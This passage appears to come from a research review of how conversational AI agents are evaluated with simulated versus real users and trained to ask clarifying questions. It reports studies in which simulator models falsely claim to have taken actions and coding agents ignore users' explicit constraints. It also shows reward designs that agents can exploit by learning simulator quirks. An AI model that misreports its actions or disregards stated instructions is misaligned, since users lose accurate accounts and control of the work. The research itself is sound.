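If the simulated users in interactive benchmarks behave differently from people, an agent's score may only measure how well it performs with a simulator. Two research teams have tested this by replacing the simulator with people. Companies and researchers have also analysed records of real use, which show how often people leave details out, interrupt the agent or give up.

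### People in place of the simulator

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in 165 retail and airline tasks from τ-bench. Three participants attempted each task. Participants read their instructions next to a chat window, talked to the agent, GPT-5.2, until they thought the task was over, and then rated the conversation. Thirty-one language models then played the same customers with the same agent.

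GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. That 14-point gap is too large to be chance, since the figure for people has a margin of error of about four points. GPT-5.2 did worse with four models trained specifically to imitate users than it did with people, but Zhou and colleagues think this was because those models had trouble following their instructions.

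In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. A participant playing the customer typed only a name and postcode when the agent asked for identification, and wasn't sure which order the return was about. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences, confirmed the item, order and refund method in a single message, and finished in three turns. In an airline task, the agent looked up the wrong booking. The participant bluntly repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to that booking anyway.

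The table shows how common some of these habits were, as a share of the user's messages.

| Type of message | People | GPT-4o as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contains polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggests a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Zhou and colleagues treat the last row as a measure of reactions to errors, but they counted phrases such as "instead" whether or not the agent had just made a mistake.

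They combine many such measures in a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100. If M is the simulator's value on one measure and H is the value for people, the similarity is

100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o therefore scores about 48 on politeness and 7 on short messages. The researchers average these similarity scores within four groups: communication style, how much information the user gives and when, clarification, and reactions to errors. A fifth component compares how often the agent succeeds with the simulator and with people on tasks of similar difficulty, and a sixth compares the ratings that simulators and people gave the agent. The index is the average of all six.

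| Component | One group of people against another | DeepSeek V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 |
| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 |
| Agent's success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek V3.1 had the highest index of any simulator, almost 17 points below that of people. About two thirds of the gap comes from style and ratings, which need not affect whether the agent completes a task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a much lower index, yet the agent's success rates with it match its success rates with people as closely as the rates for two groups of people match each other. The success-rate component is therefore a better guide than the index for choosing a simulator that gives accurate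 success rates.

More capable models don't necessarily simulate users more realistically. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2 on the index, well below the much smaller GPT-4o-mini, at 72.1. Better instructions didn't solve the problem either. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from about the human level to twice that, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

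### Do simulators raise or lower an agent's score?

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first kept GPT-4o as the agent and varied only the model simulating the user. On the retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Many neighbouring models on benchmark leaderboards differ by less than nine points, so scores from different simulators are hard to compare.

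They then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempt 18 of the tasks. To cover a range of difficulty, they ran every retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and user, and picked three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five. The simulated success rate on the 18 tasks was therefore 50.0%. Most groups had about 40 participants, who attempted four tasks each. The calibration error in the table is the average gap, in percentage points, between the success rates with people and with the simulator at each level of difficulty.

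| Participants | Success with people | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| United States, all | 45.2% | 15.1 |
| United States, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| United States, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation understates success on the hardest tasks and overstates it on moderately difficult ones. With American participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, and in only 39.0% of attempts at tasks it had completed in three of the five.

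The first half of this conclusion seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that most simulators make the agent look better, but it follows partly from how Seshadri and colleagues measured difficulty. If the agent never completed a task in simulation, its success rate with people could only be the same or higher, so these tasks could not have shown simulation overestimating the agent's success.

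Five runs also give only a rough measure of difficulty, so agents would probably complete some of these tasks if the simulation ran again. If all success rates were equally likely beforehand, agents that failed a task in all five runs would complete it in about 14% of new simulated runs. The success rate with people was higher, at 30.8%, so simulation may understate success on some hard tasks, but this evidence comes from only three tasks. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the overestimate on moderate tasks, where the same calculation predicts success in about 57% of new simulated runs, compared with 39.0% with people.

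On average, simulation overstated success in both studies, by about five points with Seshadri and colleagues' American participants and by up to 14 points in Zhou and colleagues' trial. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the agents and tasks differed and the larger figure comes from the most favourable of 31 simulators. Zhou and colleagues also grouped tasks by difficulty, using an average over all the simulators, which is a steadier measure. But they report only the size of the differences at each level, not their direction, so their results can't show whether simulation overstates or understates success on hard tasks.

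The size of the bias also depends on the user. On average, simulated scores were almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English but 11 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so subtracting one number from benchmark scores would not correct them for both groups. The difference between the groups remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. However, all participants in the first group were White and all in the second were Black, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between them. Differences between countries were not statistically significant.

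The agent succeeded less often with people than with simulated users, but small samples suggest that participants' own mistakes explain much of the gap. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of those with people, where they blamed the participant alone for 62.2%. Combining these shares, and those for joint mistakes, with the overall failure rates suggests that the agent was at least partly at fault in about 26% of all simulated conversations and 20% of those with American participants.

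Some of those mistakes come from role-playing. A participant can misread an instruction to exchange two items and ask for only one. Real customers also forget things and give wrong order numbers, but they know which items they want to exchange. Zhou and colleagues removed conversations in which a language model judged that the participant had played the role or answered the survey carelessly, but that wouldn't catch every honest mistake. Both trials may therefore understate how often the agent would succeed with real customers.

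People's judgements of success also differed from τ-bench's database check. In Zhou and colleagues' trial, participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those it marked as successes. In some cases both judgements are reasonable. For example, an agent that correctly refuses a refund passes the test, but the customer doesn't get the money. In other cases, participants may not have noticed an error in the database. Using a simulator's ratings doesn't solve this. GPT-5.1 rated task completion slightly lower than people did, but it rated the conversation itself much higher, including by 1.11 points on a three-point scale for how human the agent seemed.

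Each trial tested only one agent with people, so neither can show whether people would rank agents in the same order as simulators. Participants also acted out scripted preferences. The trials therefore don't test the simulated users in *VitaBench 2.0* or *iPrefBench*, whose preferences the agent must work out from a long history.

### Simulators that leak or invent information

A simulator can also fail by ignoring the benchmark's instructions. Jain and Sandhu (2026) checked for this in *UserProxyBench*, using 375 tasks from retail, airline, telecom and banking. Seven models took turns as the user, and GPT-5.5 was always the agent. Claude Opus 4.8 used the simulator's instructions to write several pass-or-fail criteria for each task, then graded the conversations. One common criterion was that the user should wait for the agent to ask before giving details.

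GPT-5.5's average success rate was between 72.0% and 79.6% with six of the seven user simulators. It was 64.4% with the other, GPT-5.4-mini, which accounts for half of the overall spread.

In 24.4% of successful conversations, the simulator broke at least one of its rules. The most common fault was giving information too early. One simulated phone customer opened with a name and number before the agent had asked for either. Others made things up. One claimed to be turning off airplane mode but never used the tool to do it. In another conversation, the same model said a picture message had gone through when the last check had failed.

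Jain and Sandhu's results give little support to Zhou and colleagues' suggestion that agents do better with simulators partly because simulators volunteer so much information. When the simulator disclosed something early, success rates were about four points lower on average, although the direction of the effect varied between simulators and domains. Simulators abandoned the user's goal less often, but this lowered success by about 52 points.

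Early disclosure matters more for what the test measures. In successful conversations where the simulator gave details too soon, the agent asked 0.26 fewer questions and made about one fewer tool call. If a simulated diner mentions the client in the first message, an agent that would never have asked about clients gets the same score as one that would have. A benchmark meant to test clarification then tests something easier, and readers can't tell this from the success rate.

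The grading isn't perfect. In the telecom tasks, a program that checks whether the simulated user carried out the required actions found 54 conversations in which the user had missed one. Claude Opus 4.8 had passed the simulator on every criterion in 23 of them. A simulator that follows its instructions may also behave unlike a real person. Many people would fail these criteria because they start a call to a phone company by giving their name and number.

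### How often people leave details out

People in the human trials had complete instructions, so the trials can't show how often real requests lack something important. Researchers use records of real conversations to find that out.

*On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) gives an early estimate of how often people's requests leave out needed details. The researchers used a language model to classify 600 English requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. More than 23% were difficult to answer well because they lacked a detail. GPT-4 usually answered such requests directly instead of asking for the missing information. The researchers suspect that the true share is higher among ordinary users, because many people in the collection had experience with writing prompts. *WildChat* (2024),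 a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, also notes that requests often leave things unstated and need more than one exchange, but it gives no percentage.

The category behind Herlihy and colleagues' 23% figure mixes details that an assistant could infer or look up with ones that only the user can supply, so the figure doesn't estimate how often a personal assistant should ask a question. One user asked for parking near 72nd Street, and an assistant on their phone could look up which city they were in. Another wanted to know why a friend barely talked to them anymore, which a search of their calendar wouldn't explain.

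Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions with coding agents for moments when the developer objected to something the agent had done. They used GPT-5.4 to find and classify these moments. A second check discarded almost half of the candidates, leaving 16,118 episodes, each of which could have more than one label.

In 27% of the episodes, the agent misread what the developer wanted. In 44% of those, or about 12% of all episodes, the request had left out something important. For example, one developer asked for pagination and wanted numbered pages, but the agent took the request to mean a page that loads more results as the user scrolls.

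Agents ignored what the developer had said more often than they misread incomplete requests. They broke an explicit constraint in 38% of episodes, and Tang and colleagues attribute about three quarters of those cases to a failure to follow instructions. That is about 28% of all episodes, more than twice the share for misread requests. By this measure, better questions would help with a sizeable minority of complaints, but not with those where the agent ignored a constraint the user had already stated.

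The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the labels for causes are among the least reliable in the study. Two human experts agreed on them 65% of the time, and GPT-5.4 matched their final verdict 72% of the time. Second, the study counts only objections that developers typed into the conversation. Developers who state a rule will probably notice and complain when the agent breaks it, but those who leave out a detail may accept the agent's guess or fix the code themselves, and the study would miss both cases.

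### Conversations that people abandon or restart

If agents get lost in long conversations, we would expect some users to give up and start again. Huang and colleagues found an example in WildChat. Over ten turns, a user worked with GPT-4 on a program that was supposed to keep a population of ten individuals. The first six turns went well, but then the model introduced a bug, and its attempted fixes changed the population to two, then eight, then two again. The user finally asked for a summary of the conversation to paste into a new one.

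Huang and colleagues don't report how often this happens, and counting it would be difficult. Most conversations end without comment, so it is hard to tell whether the user had the answer or was fed up. A restart is visible only if someone can link the two conversations and recognise that they share a purpose.

Automated use makes repeated requests in chat logs harder to interpret. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot use changes over time, found that 39% of conversations in the 4.8-million-conversation version of WildChat begin with the same 500 characters as at least 99 others. Many of these probably come from programs that send one template over and over, for instance to generate prompts for an image model. In a count of repeated requests, each of those programs would look like a very persistent user.

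Repeated attempts within a conversation are easier to count. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) sorted user messages from multi-turn WildChat conversations into five types.

| Type of message | Share of users' messages |
|---|---|
| First request | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Asks for another attempt, with feedback | 26.51% |
| Asks for another attempt, without feedback | 4.77% |
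| Positive feedback | 1.25% |

Excluding first requests, 43% of messages asked the model to try again. Only one message in 80 expressed approval, but people seldom write back just to say an answer was fine, so the low rate doesn't mean users were unhappy.

People may ask a model to try again even when it hasn't failed. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) describes an assistant that finds and generates images for a company's customers. People who used its chat rephrased their requests 44.4% of the time, compared with 33.1% for people who searched an ordinary gallery. Gallery users usually tried again because the results were poor, while chat users mostly did so because they had seen a picture and wanted it changed, for example to make it bluer. The chat's recorded abandonment rate of 59.5% was also too high, because it included people who left the chat and then exported their picture.

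Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. Among sessions that ran into trouble, users who appeared to be novices at the task abandoned 19%, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. A session counted as abandoned if it failed and produced no code. Across all sessions, novices achieved a success confirmed in the record, such as a passing test, in 15% of theirs, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge.

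People who know more may get better results because they give better instructions, but the way expertise was measured could also contribute to the link. Although the comparison allows for the type and estimated value of the work, Claude judged both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round, so a session that went badly for other reasons could make its user look like a novice.

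Some failures never enter the records. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish them alongside their code. A language model gave the sessions an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100. The researchers calculate that if 20% of all sessions had failed and gone unrecorded, the true average would be 58.6.

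### How often agents ask and users interrupt

If an agent asks too few questions, its users should have to interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that, across about 500,000 Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude classified the reasons for a large sample of stops and interruptions, and the table lists the most common ones.

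| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add missing technical context or correct it | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
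| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about one stop in eight was meant to clarify an unclear request. Nearly a third of interruptions supplied context or a correction, which suggests that the agent often carried on when it lacked something it needed. This category also includes corrections of plain mistakes, so it doesn't show how often a question would have helped. Few interruptions were changes of mind, though a user can also wait for the agent to finish and change the request in the next message.

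Baumann and colleagues, by contrast, report that coding agents rarely stop to ask, even though about 69% of their data comes from Claude Code. The two findings can both be true, because users in their collection interrupted agents in 4.5% of turns, and an agent could ask more often than that and still ask rarely. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in another 45.7% of turns, so counting interruptions alone greatly understates how often users are dissatisfied. The developers in this collection are early adopters who chose to share their sessions, so they may be unusually demanding.

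Users interrupt Claude Code more often as they gain experience. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent act without approving each step in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Anthropic thinks they have switched from checking every action in advance to watching and stepping in when necessary. They may also give the agent harder work. Either could raise the interruption rate even if the agent serves experienced users no worse.

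Nearly all of this evidence concerns programming, where a developer can usually undo a bad change. Anthropic also examined almost a million individual tool calls by other companies' agents built on its models, about half of them for software engineering. Restaurant reservations were among the small, well-defined jobs in which agents mostly followed explicit instructions. Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But the company could not connect the tool calls into whole tasks, so it couldn't tell whether a reservation suited the diner or whether the agent asked about the guests first.

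None of these studies reports separately on personal assistants that manage one person's calendar, messages and bookings. The same methods would probably find fewer of these assistants' mistakes, because users may notice them only after the conversation has ended. A developer who sees the wrong kind of pagination can object within minutes, but a diner may not discover that the wrong table was booked until they arrive at the restaurant, and is unlikely to go back to the conversation to complain.

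### Why frequency seldom reveals the cause

Even a complete usage record wouldn't show what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently. Claude Code asks more questions on harder tasks, so any comparison between sessions with and without questions also compares harder tasks with easier ones.

Suppose an assistant handles 100 simple bookings and 100 complicated ones, and that asking a question helps with both kinds. It asks one in 20 of the simple bookings and 80 of the complicated ones.

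| Kind of booking | Success when it asked | Success when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Complicated | 48 of 80 (60%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All | 67 of 100 (67%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

An analyst who saw only the bottom row would wrongly conclude that questions do harm. Separating the bookings by difficulty corrects the mistake here, but in real records the analyst has to estimate difficulty from the conversation, and the agent's questions may make a task look difficult.

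The records also don't include the user's goal. Researchers who write a benchmark task know that the fourth guest is a client, but when they read a log, they know this only if someone mentions it. If the user says nothing and the agent books the ordinary table, a reader can't tell whether the agent guessed correctly or made an error that nobody reported. Even when the user complains, the reader can seldom tell from the complaint why the agent chose the wrong table.

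Researchers can recover some of this information by replaying logged conversations with one element changed, as Huang and colleagues did when they removed the agent's earlier replies, but a replay can't show how the user would have responded to a question the agent never asked. A company that runs an assistant could find out by having it ask one extra question before a random share of the bookings it would otherwise make at once. The company could then compare how often people changed or cancelled a booking, or stopped using the assistant, with and without the extra question.

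## Training experiments: rewarding agents for asking and adapting

Researchers can test how training affects an agent's behaviour by taking one model, keeping the tasks the same and changing what earns a reward. Usage records can't show this because they cover only the training the agent actually had. If the retrained model asks better questions or adapts better to its users, it was able to learn the skill, and the skill's earlier absence was at least partly due to training. The experiment doesn't show which part of the original training was responsible, because a new reward can correct a weakness whatever caused it.

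### Scoring a reply by what follows

Two studies from early 2025 tried to remove the incentive to guess by rewarding a reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, had a simulated user continue the conversation after each candidate reply m, and scored the reply by the average result:

reward(m) = E[R*(conversation so far, m, future turns)].

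R* rises with success at the task and with a language model's rating of the interaction, and falls as the conversation gets longer. Scoring only the immediate reply, even on the same criteria, produced a weaker assistant.

The training made models more likely to ask for clarification. After training on programming conversations, Llama-3.1-8B did so on 53% of ambiguous questions in an unrelated test, up from 16%. But it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%, so some of the new questions were unnecessary. In a trial where 201 people wrote documents with an assistant that had no tools, the training raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%.

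The second study, *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), examined how to credit individual turns for a good result. During training, a separate critic model is given the correct solution, which is hidden from the agent, and scores each of the agent's turns. The agent can therefore earn credit for a question that uncovers something the solution needs. On programming and web-design tasks with a simulated partner, this raised success rates by 6 percentage points compared with other multi-turn training methods.

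### Three rewards for one attempt

Neither study rewarded an agent for adapting to different users. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combined rewards for finishing the task, asking questions the user could easily answer and respecting the user's preferences. They trained the open model Seed-OSS-36B to find the functions in a software project that need changing and to answer difficult research questions with a search tool.

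A language model first makes each request vague, keeping at most one key detail. The average software request shrinks from 194 words to 11, and the average research question from 97 to 18. One research question identifies a school or college by a list of events, including a three-day event in 2002 in support of a group of people. In the vague version, the only clue is that the institution "once held a three-day event in 2002". GPT-5-Nano simulates the user and has the full request, and the agent can ask it questions through a tool.

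The simulated user then grades the effort that each question costs.

| Effort | What the question asks for | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Something in the full request | +0.05 if all questions are of this kind |
| Medium | Something outside the request, so the user thinks about it and says "I don't know" | −0.1 per question |
| High | Something the user would have to work out, such as by reading the code | −0.5 per question |

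Each user also has one of 20 preferences about the conversation, such as one question at a time, multiple-choice questions only, or no questions at all. The agent earns 0.05 for complying fully and loses an amount that depends on the preference for each violation. The total reward is the sum

R = R_task + R_effort + R_preference.

In this example, which uses invented task scores, a user prefers one question at a time and the agent makes four attempts at finding the faulty functions. The attempt in which the agent asks no question earns no bonus.

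| What the agent does | Task | Effort | Preference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Asks one low-effort question | 0.70 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.80 |
| Asks that question, then two that the user can't answer | 0.75 | −0.20 | +0.05 | 0.60 |
| Asks the user to track down the fault | 0.90 | −0.50 | +0.05 | 0.45 |

The training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task (eight in this study) and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The average total here is about 0.56, and asking the one easy question scores above that, so the model learns to ask it. If only the task score counted, the model would learn to make the user do the work. If the user had wanted no questions, any question would have lowered the total by a full point, and guessing would have scored best.

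The method also caps the total at 1 and raises negative totals to 0 before comparing attempts. A perfect answer therefore earns the same with or without a well-chosen question. The small bonuses matter only when the answer is incomplete or wrong, or when they offset a penalty.

### What each reward changed

Sun and colleagues then trained the same model with one or more rewards removed. The table gives scores out of 100 for vague requests. The effort score is the share of attempts that required low effort from the user. An attempt in which the agent gives a wrong answer without asking anything counts as high effort.

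| Rewards | Software: task | Software: effort | Software: preference | Research: task | Research: effort | Research: preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 | 18.2 | 37.6 | 64.8 |
| All three | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 | 26.6 | 47.7 | 76.9 |
| No effort reward | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 | 23.0 | 44.8 | 77.2 |
| No preference reward | 55.5 | 87.2 | 47.3 | 26.6 | 47.4 | 55.5 |
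| Task only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 | 25.5 | 39.6 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5, for comparison | 55.8 | 36.6 | 13.0 | 22.5 | 43.2 | 71.4 |

Training on task success alone made the agent worse at respecting preferences than it was before training, by 12 points on software and 17 on research. Adding the other two rewards reversed this decline. Since the tasks and the starting model were the same, this is good evidence that rewarding only task success can make an agent less attentive to its user.

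Asking easy questions and respecting preferences made the agent more pleasant to work with, but did not clearly make it better at the task. Removing the effort reward lowered task success by three or four points, but the agent trained on task success alone did about as well as the one trained with all three rewards.

Training raised the average of the model's six scores from 45.3 to 62.0. Sun and colleagues report this 16.7-point increase as an average gain over baselines including GPT-5, but GPT-5 averages 40.4, so the lead over it is 21.6 points. More than half of that lead comes from the preference score on software tasks, where GPT-5 did very badly. The lead in task success is only 0.4 points on software and 4.1 on research. The preference score excludes attempts in which the agent asked nothing, so an agent gets no credit for asking nothing when the user wanted no questions.

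The trained agent learned when to ask as well as how. On vague software requests, the share of attempts with at least one question rose from 50% to 100%, while it stayed low on complete requests. Questions that the user couldn't answer became more common at first during training and then rarer, which suggests that the agent learned to ask before it learned what to ask. In a preliminary experiment without bonuses or penalties for questions, the agent asked 4.65 questions on average, and only about half were good. With both, it asked 1.1 on average, and 93% were good.

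Asking questions recovered much, but not all, of the performance lost to vague wording. On software tasks, the score for vague requests was 44.1 without interaction and, according to the study's table, 56.3 with it. The study's introduction gives 64.5 as the score with interaction, but its results section gives 64.5 as the score for precise requests, which fits the table. If the results section is right, interaction closed about 60% of the gap between vague and precise requests.

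### New preferences, harder tasks and real programmers

Eight of the 20 preferences were absent from training, including those for questions in Italian, in capital letters, without commas, or with a joke. The agent got better at respecting these too. An agent trained without the preference reward improved at first and then declined, and its compliance with a request for questions in JSON, a data format, fell from nearly 100% to about 30%. An agent can evidently learn to follow stated rules in general, but most of these rules concern how a question looks, and a program could check several of them.

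The agent's habit of asking carried over to a harder task, which required repairing the software as well as finding the right functions. Its success rate rose from 29% to about 36% on 100 tasks when requests were vague, but fell slightly, from 55.8% to about 53%, when they were precise.

Thirty-three people with programming experience then took part in 300 repair-task sessions, 100 with the trained agent, 100 with the original model and 100 with GPT-5.

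| Measure | Original model | Trained agent | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 3.45 | 3.75 | 3.79 |
| Problems resolved | 70% | 71% | 85% |

Training raised the agent's rating although it solved hardly any more problems, so people seem to have valued how it worked with them. It asked questions in 98% of sessions, and participants found the number about right in 79%. But they said it respected their preferences in only 68% of sessions, compared with 89% for simulated users on the easier task. It also asked more high-effort questions than the other two agents, even though training penalised them heavily. Some participants complained that questions were generic and that an agent kept asking for details they didn't have.

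### Sharing credit between turns

Sun and colleagues' method gives every word in an attempt the same score, so a wasted question in a successful attempt gets as much credit as a useful one. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of assigning credit. They built eight practice environments, including travel planning from their earlier *UserBench*, customer service from τ-bench, and games in which the agent must guess what the user is thinking. Each environment gives the agent small rewards as it makes progress.

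A whole conversation can be scored by the plain sum of its per-turn rewards, Σ rₜ, or by a discounted sum, Σ γᵗ⁻¹ rₜ, which gives less weight to later rewards. If the agent earns its only point by finding the right hotel, the plain sum is 1 whether that happens on turn 3 or turn 9. With γ at 0.9, the discounted scores are 0.81 and 0.43, so training favours the quicker conversation. Training can also either give all turns in a conversation the same credit or give more to those that led to a reward.

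Discounting raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 0.508 to 0.565 and the smaller Qwen3-4B's from 0.466 to 0.527. Giving every turn equal credit worked at least as well as two more elaborate schemes. Qian and colleagues conclude that the score for the whole conversation matters more than how it is divided among turns.

That conclusion rests largely on travel planning, which accounts for 471 of the 1,010 test tasks. In customer service, where the agent has to operate tools, the 8B model completed five fewer of the 165 tasks with discounting, while the 4B model completed eleven more. These mixed results don't settle how to share credit when an agent acts on a database.

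Training helped most in the environments where it took place. Qwen3-4B's travel score rose from 0.14 to 0.51, ahead of GPT-4o at 0.36 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.35. In the three environments not used in training, its scores rose from 0.49 to 0.61 in a guessing game, from 1.74 to 1.81 in a test of drawing out what the user wants, and from 0.856 to 0.864 in web search.

Before training with rewards, the models learned to imitate conversations in which GPT-4o played both sides. Models that skipped this stage stopped improving early. A plausible reason is that rewards can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally, so an agent that almost never asks a useful question is rarely rewarded for asking one.

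### When part of the reply never arrives

Simulated users in training usually answer clearly and in full. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training an agent on less complete answers prepares it for them. Each sentence in the simulated user's replies had a 20% or 40% chance of being replaced by the word "inaudible", and the simulated user was not told which sentences the agent had missed. The tasks came from the retail part of τ²-Bench and from ToolWOZ, in which agents book restaurants, hotels and trains. The table gives success rates for Qwen3.5-4B.

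| Replies in training | Retail: complete | Retail: 40% withheld | Bookings: complete | Bookings: 40% withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Complete | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 20% withheld | 45.1% | 40.2% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| 40% withheld | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Training with incomplete replies wasn't reliably better than training with complete ones. The largest gain was 2.5 points, on bookings, but three training runs with identical settings differed by as much as 6.1 points. Mixing complete and incomplete replies, or withholding more as training went on, didn't clearly help either.

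Warning the agent that replies might be incomplete made it ask five times as often after a gap, but its success on bookings barely changed. Bao and colleagues also resumed these conversations in different ways from 150 places where a needed detail seemed to be missing. Restoring the user's reply raised the score by 11 points. Asking the user once to repeat it recovered 41% of that gain, while asking after every gap recovered only 12%. A later check found that some of the 150 places were mislabelled, and on the 105 correctly labelled ones a single request recovered 25%.

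What did help was more precise credit. In the team's own method, STAGPO, the agent writes a private note before each action, listing what the task needs, what is missing and what it has tried. Training then compares turns from different attempts whose notes describe the same situation. Suppose three attempts reach the point where the agent knows the area and the number of guests but not the day. One asks for the day and succeeds four turns later, another asks and succeeds six turns later, and the third books without asking and fails. With a discount of 0.95 per turn, the three choices are worth

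0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81, 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74 and 0.

Their average is 0.52, so asking earns extra credit and booking blindly loses it, however well or badly the rest of each conversation went.

With 40% of sentences withheld, the 4B model succeeded on 81.5% of bookings after STAGPO training, compared with 74.8% after ordinary training. For a 2B model, the rates were 76.8% and 72.0%. The note alone did not cause the gain, since a 2B model that wrote the same notes but received ordinary credit reached only 60.1%. On the retail tasks, STAGPO also gave partial credit for unfinished work, which may account for its lead there.

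Qian and colleagues found that dividing credit between turns matters little, but their schemes divided it by the size and timing of rewards. STAGPO compares different actions in the same situation, which may explain why its results differ. When the only reward comes at the end, its timing can't show whether asking for the day or repeating a failed search made the difference.

The test is easier than real use in one respect, because the agent can see from the word "inaudible" that something is missing. It gets no such signal when a user forgets to mention a client.

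### Learning the simulator's habits

An agent trained against one simulated user may learn to work well with that simulator instead of with people. Role-playing models behave differently from people, as the human trials found, so the agent could earn high rewards by relying on simulator behaviour that it won't encounter in real users.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this objection in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of a small chat assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, changing only the user simulator. One simulator was a language model told to role-play a user. Another was the same model after further training on users' messages in WildChat conversations. Language models scored the results from 0 to 100.

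| User in the test | Original assistant | Trained with role-play | Trained with human-based simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Human-based simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second human-based simulator, built from other conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

Training with a role-play simulator added 20 points when the same simulator played the user in testing, but 12 when a different user was used. Then 283 people wrote texts with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply on each turn. They chose the role-play assistant over the original 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They chose the assistant trained with the human-based simulator over the original 58.1% of the time, and over the role-play assistant 57.3% of the time.

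Using a larger model for the role-play didn't produce a significantly better assistant. Giving the role-play model real opening messages and varied personalities helped on a benchmark of real requests, but the human-based simulator still did better, and making it larger improved results further.

Passing a test with a second simulator is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, especially if both simulators are role-playing models. Sun and colleagues replaced their GPT-5-Nano simulator with four other models and found that task success stayed between 54.7 and 58.1. Qian and colleagues trained with Qwen3-32B and tested with GPT-4o. These results show that their agents did not depend on the peculiarities of one model, but the simulators may all behave in ways that people don't.

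Other studies with people count against the strong form of the objection. Wu and colleagues trained a writing assistant with role-playing models, and Sun and colleagues trained a coding agent with them. People rated both above the models they started from. Qian and colleagues' agents scored higher in two guessing games when they played with people than with GPT-4o, because people gave more helpful hints. However, *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) reports that this test had only five participants.

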